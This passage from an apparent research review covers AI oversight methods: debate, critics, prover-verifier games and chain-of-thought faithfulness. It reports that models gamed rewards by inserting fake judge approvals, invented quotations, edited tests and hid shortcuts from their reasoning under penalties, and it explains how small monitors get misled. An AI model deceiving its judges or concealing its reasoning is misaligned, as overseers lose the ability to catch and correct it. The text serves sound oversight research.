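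The other two judges gained nothing. Their critics were no better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less themselves after hearing from a critic, and summarised its opinion instead of testing it. Where the critic helped, it gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. One independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can only suggest a rule.

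In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific topics, such as the safety of mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposing statements. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Hearing a single consultant didn't help them.

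That improvement is real, but it leaves people not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters hadn't discussed, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. Among AI judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance. Judges that already judge most claims correctly have less room to improve, and debaters have more chances to talk them out of a correct answer.

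### Training a model through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training on debates makes a model right more often. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison where an answer key supplied the reward.

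In the ordinary condition, the judge read the solution and voted eight times on whether it was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, and the judge read its critique before voting. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
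| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key, though this is only about 2 points. It made a more important difference later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling while the reward kept rising, as it did without a critic. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

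The model trained without a critic learned crude tricks for convincing the judge, such as adding comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge and said the solution was correct. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. These tricks didn't develop in the debate condition, though the solver still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

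The critic didn't become honest either. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the judge rejected them, so it gradually stopped confirming them. It learned to point out real gaps and also to quibble about the wording of the problem. In early experiments without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words, and they expect debate training to produce this kind of manipulation unless developers constrain the debaters. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

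They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped the judge and raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

A solver can improve even while its critic makes false accusations. One explanation is that training only needs the judge to accept right solutions more often than wrong ones. If false accusations persuade the judge to reject half of the right solutions and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the solver still does better by being right. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which a solver's accuracy also rose while its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

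The simpler remedies that Kenton and colleagues tried did not work. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster manipulation than showing it one. Critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Similarly, a fixed critic became less useful in Li and colleagues' experiments with agents. Debate training also took more steps to reach its peak. Mathematical answers are definitely right or wrong, so a critic can appeal to facts that may be missing in a dispute about values or the quality of a research plan.

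### Discussion among copies is a different method

Some researchers also use "debate" to mean that several models read one another's answers and revise their own. The models do this while answering a question, with no change to their weights and often with no judge. Any gain may come from combining several answers rather than from the discussion.

Suppose three copies of a model each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another. Without any discussion, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. Suppose the copies then talk, and each adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. On average, 70 per cent of their answers are still right. But if they all settle on one member's answer, the vote is also right only 70 per cent of the time, and the benefit of voting is lost. Discussion improves the answers only if right arguments persuade the copies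 more often than wrong ones do.

A fair test therefore compares discussion with a vote among the same number of independent answers. When Huang and colleagues ran this test, the vote scored 5 points higher. Tayal and colleagues, citing Choi and colleagues, report that discussion among models doesn't consistently beat simpler methods that use a single model. They add that models with the same biases tend to reach a redundant consensus.

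Carro and colleagues found that when judges deliberated in non-diverse groups, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even if the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

### Training answers that are easy to check

A developer can also train the judge, so that the same trick doesn't keep fooling it. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with *prover-verifier games*, in which a small model, the verifier, judges solutions from a larger model, the prover. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when it plays a helpful role, and of wrong solutions when it plays a deceptive one.

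Between rounds, the verifier trains on solutions from both roles and learns which were correct. The deceptive prover supplies examples of errors that the verifier still misses. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model can tell apart from the deceptive ones, which encourages it to spell out its steps. Elasky and colleagues note that the aim is to make reasoning legible rather than conclusions true.

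A prover trained to be correct and also convince a small verifier solves fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method also needs an answer key during training, so it can't directly replace human judgment on tasks without one. For those tasks, a developer would have to train the model on checkable problems and hope that it still writes clearly on the others.

### When acceptance is evidence of a right answer

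A judge's acceptance is evidence that an answer is right to the extent that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In one of Wang's experiments, a threshold on the judge's confidence initially let through 80 per cent of right answers and 27 per cent of wrong ones, so passing it roughly tripled the odds that an answer was right. After 100 steps of training against that judge, 86 per cent of wrong answers passed. Even if every right answer also passed, passing would raise the odds by only about a sixth.

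An argument that would be good evidence from a model never trained against the judge can be nearly worthless from one that was. A new judge helps only if it misses different errors than the old one. Wen and colleagues' evaluators played no part in the training, yet the models still misled them, apparently because the same features that raised the reward also persuaded the evaluators.

An opponent can help ensure that a judge's acceptance is still evidence that the answer is right, but it has to know more than the judge about whether the answer is right and point to something the judge can test. The objection "this fails on an empty list" meets both conditions, while "this is not a sufficient proof" gives the judge only another opinion. The model also needs a realistic chance of finding the right answer. In the failed replication, accuracy rose well above chance only after both the model and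 its judge could read the full passage.

Developers can estimate how far to trust a judge by testing it on the current model's wrong answers to problems with known solutions. They need to repeat the test during training, because a judge's early results are a poor guide to how it will treat errors the model learns to make later.

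## Does a model's stated reasoning show what produced its answer?

When a supervisor asks an agent why it changed a line of code, the model generates the explanation just as it generated the code, and training affects both. Many models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, which developers read for signs of mistakes or misconduct. How much a supervisor can learn from either text depends on its faithfulness, or how closely it reflects what produced the answer.

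A correct explanation can still be unfaithful. The agent repairing the Django patch might say it compared `real_apps` with `None` because an empty list would otherwise skip the check. That is a good reason for the change, but the agent may have made it only because it recognised the bug from its training data.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily read a model's reasons from its internal computation, so they usually look for signs in its behaviour. The standard test works like this:

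1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option. For example, the prompt might say that an expert favours C.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which it does.

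Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the biasing features.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that had such training. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so detail does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

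Anthropic also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning modestly more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training instead taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. The second result matters more for supervision, because supervisors most need to catch agents that have learned to exploit a faulty reward.

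### Results from newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed about 29 per cent of the answers. Among those changed answers, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

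How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Averaged over the models, it acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9 per cent of the time. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model reported 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A single faithfulness score can therefore hide large differences between situations.

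A supervisor who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who can also read the private reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The keyword search can also overcount acknowledgements, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it.

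The scores also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that came from a user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.06). Small differences between models in such tests are therefore weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

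Few comparable figures exist for the strongest current models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different measures, while Google DeepMind has covered the subject in separate research but not systematically in its safety reports. Mayne and colleagues, who are independent of the developers, have tested 18 frontier models, which shows that a common test is feasible.

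### What the hint test can miss

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have reported its reasoning accurately. Suppose it is undecided between answers B and C, and a hint leads it to examine C more closely. If it then finds a sound argument for C and writes it down, both the hint and the argument influenced its answer. A 2026 paper cited in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) has this objection as its title: "Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization."

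One test that doesn't need a hint is to ask a question and its reverse, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether it is shorter. If the model says yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one argument is probably a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists this as one sign of unfaithfulness, and reports that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

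Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text it had written. Young reports that the results varied substantially by task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a similar idea to score 16 frontier models on whether their written steps are necessary for the answer and whether they are sufficient.

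These experiments suggest when a supervisor can trust a model's stated reasoning more. Studies have found that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when a problem is hard enough that the model needs to write out intermediate results to solve it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that breaking a question into smaller ones also made the reasoning more faithful, which is a point in favour of Socratic questioning. For some tasks, a model can write its reasoning as a program for a computer to run, so that the stated reasoning does produce the answer, but this doesn't work for open-ended questions.

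Stated reasoning can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help reveal misconduct even if it omits much of what influenced the model. A mention of a shortcut is much more informative than the absence of one. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

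### Reasoning towards a conclusion that training has fixed

A faithful account of bad reasoning can still mislead a supervisor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, study *motivated reasoning*, in which a model favours a conclusion from the start, emphasises the reasons for it and downplays those against it. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, as a model might report its biased reasoning accurately, or write a careful argument that played no part in producing its answer.

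The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct by reinforcement learning in five settings. In one, the reward favoured complying with harmful requests. In the others, it favoured one side of a choice, such as a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Training ran for ten passes through the data. The format of the model's reasoning affected the reward, but its content did not.

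The researchers then tested the model on new prompts with a "constitution" of principles opposed to what it had learned. For instance, a model trained to take the early payoff was told to favour long-term benefit. In all five settings, the model followed the constitution less as training progressed, and its reasoning contained more and more strained justifications. In one case, it chose the immediate payoff and dismissed the larger one by saying "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would make people angry and so help to combat racism.

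A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. Its score was within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 sampled cases, so the measured rise in motivated reasoning doesn't seem to be an artefact of Gemini's scoring.

To test whether the justifications could persuade a judge, Howe and Carroll asked the original Llama model to decide whether each response complied with the constitution. It judged every response twice, once with only the final answer and once with the reasoning as well. They counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in every setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was misled much less often, approving at most 2 of about 60 such cases at any stage.

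The count leaves out any violations that the small judge caught only because it read the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether hiding the reasoning would have been better overall. But developers can't always rely on a stronger judge. Howe and Carroll note that companies usually monitor models with smaller ones to save time and money, and a small monitor that accepts a justification has no reason to refer the case to a larger one.

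Some features of the experiment probably exaggerated the effect. In the four settings about choices, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought correct before it considered the constitution, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When the researchers asked it only to follow the constitution, it complied more often, though in most settings compliance still fell and motivated reasoning still rose. Every training example in each setting also rewarded the unwanted behaviour, and the researchers don't know what would happen if only, say, 5 per cent did. They ran each experiment only once.

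Baum (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum analyses incentives and argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning itself.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI researchers explained in *CoT Monitoring* that they wanted to read their models' reasoning because, as they scaled up reinforcement learning, agents found more complex exploits that were harder to detect from their actions alone. Howe and Carroll report that the same research also found that penalising models for what their reasoning revealed could teach them to obscure their reasoning while continuing the behaviour.

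Google later found a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The table shows how the run changed from start to end.

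| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that training had removed most of the problem, when it had grown. If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

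Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size in larger runs. But the effect was in the same direction as OpenAI's earlier finding, and this time nobody was trying to produce it.

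### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In the comparison run, which had no such penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This policy gives developers a chance to notice the shortcuts and repair the reward, though it doesn't stop the model from taking them.

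Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes one cause of unfaithful reasoning but does not make the reasoning faithful. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for the answer can change the reasoning too. Howe and Carroll did not reward or penalize the content of the reasoning and still found motivated reasoning. Anthropic's figure of less than 2 per cent also came from training on outcomes.

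### Rewarding an honest account separately

Developers can also ask the model for a second text whose only purpose is to be honest. OpenAI published one such method, called *confessions*, in December 2025. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task.

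Separating the rewards matters because an agent could otherwise lose reward by admitting that it cheated. Suppose an agent edits a test so that its patch passes, and earns 1 point. If it would lose the point by admitting this, training favours silence. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns another for the admission, so training favours telling the truth. The agent is still rewarded for cheating, but its admission alerts the developer, who can then fix the test that allowed it.

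*Split Personality Training* reports that OpenAI's trained models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ECHO) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also became more likely to admit hidden objectives when questioned in adversarial tests, without being trained to do so. Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chats can also improve its reports about itself.

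OpenAI's method and the one from Li and colleagues both change the weights the model uses for its task, so the training could in principle make it worse at that task. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour.

All of these methods still need a judge to decide whether a confession is honest before rewarding it. That is easiest when the record shows what the agent did, such as editing a test file. A confession about motives is harder to check, and a model whose reasoning is motivated in Howe and Carroll's sense may sincerely report that it followed the rules when it didn't.

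Agents often disclose their shortcuts even without this training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had exploited one. In 59.3 per cent of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut in writing or questioned whether the method was valid. But in 42.7 per cent of all the runs, the agent described the shortcut and presented it as a success. A supervisor reading those reports could find the problem, but only by examining the method rather than accepting the agent's verdict.

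### Checking explanations against behaviour

A model's explanation of its behavior implies predictions about what it would do in other circumstances, and researchers can test them. Suppose an agent edits a test and then says it misunderstood the task. If that was the reason, telling the agent that the grader is easy to fool should not change how often it edits tests. If it edits more tests after being told, its explanation is at best incomplete.

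An Alignment Forum post, *why do models task game*, applies this approach to several recent models. It examines whether task gaming, roughly the same thing as taking shortcuts, is a crude habit, a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted, or something more calculated. The researchers found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to task game depended on what the model believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success could earn points. Neither a fixed habit nor a simple misreading of the instructions would vary with those beliefs.

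This check works even when the stated reasoning is useless, because it relies on what the model does. But researchers must run the agent many times and think of the right factor to vary. The check also reveals tendencies over many runs rather than the cause of one decision, so it is better suited to auditing a model than to supervising each of its answers.

### Criticising the work and criticising the reasoning

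A supervisor who trains an agent with language can critique its work or its reasoning. Running the code can confirm a critique of the work, such as "An empty list never reaches the check." If the supervisor critiques the reasoning instead, for example with "You shouldn't have considered editing the test," the agent can satisfy the critique either by giving up the idea or by no longer writing it down.

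Suppose an honest attempt earns 1 point half the time, while a shortcut always earns it. A developer then deducts 1 point either for shortcuts that the agent mentions in its reasoning or for shortcuts that a reviewer finds in the code. The reviewer doesn't see the reasoning and finds 70 per cent of the shortcuts. The table shows the agent's average reward.

| What the agent does | Penalty based on the reasoning | Penalty based on the code |
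| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0.3 |

Under a penalty based on its reasoning, the agent earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A penalty based on the code makes honest work the most rewarding option, and the agent gains nothing by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. If the reviewer found fewer than half of the shortcuts, taking them would earn more than honest work even under this penalty, but the agent would still have no incentive to stop mentioning them. Critiques of the reasoning are therefore riskier to train on, because they can damage the evidence a supervisor would use to discover that training had gone wrong.

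The risk is smaller when the reasoning is what the model was asked to produce, as in a mathematical proof. If a critic objects that the third step doesn't follow, anyone can check that step, and deleting it would leave a gap in the proof. The risk is greater when a model is penalised for what its reasoning reveals, such as a doubt or an intention to cheat.

Teaching a model what to write in its reasoning also makes that reasoning weaker evidence of what produced its answer, even without penalties. Deliberative alignment, for example, trains models to imitate reasoning that cites a safety policy. That reasoning may guide the model's conduct, but the model would have learned to write it whether or not it did. Self-distillation from critiques could raise a similar problem if the training target includes reasoning, because the model would learn to write as if it had found the error unaided when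 a teacher had pointed it out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends comparing faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, which would show whether training has this effect.

A critic can teach an agent to hide its shortcuts even if it comments only on the code. If the critic finds shortcuts by reading the agent's reasoning, it criticises only those the agent mentioned, so training rewards the agent for not mentioning them. A critic whose comments feed into training should therefore see only the patch and the test results. It will miss some shortcuts that the reasoning would have revealed, so a developer can have a separate monitor read the reasoning and use its findings to repair the tests rather than to penalise the agent.
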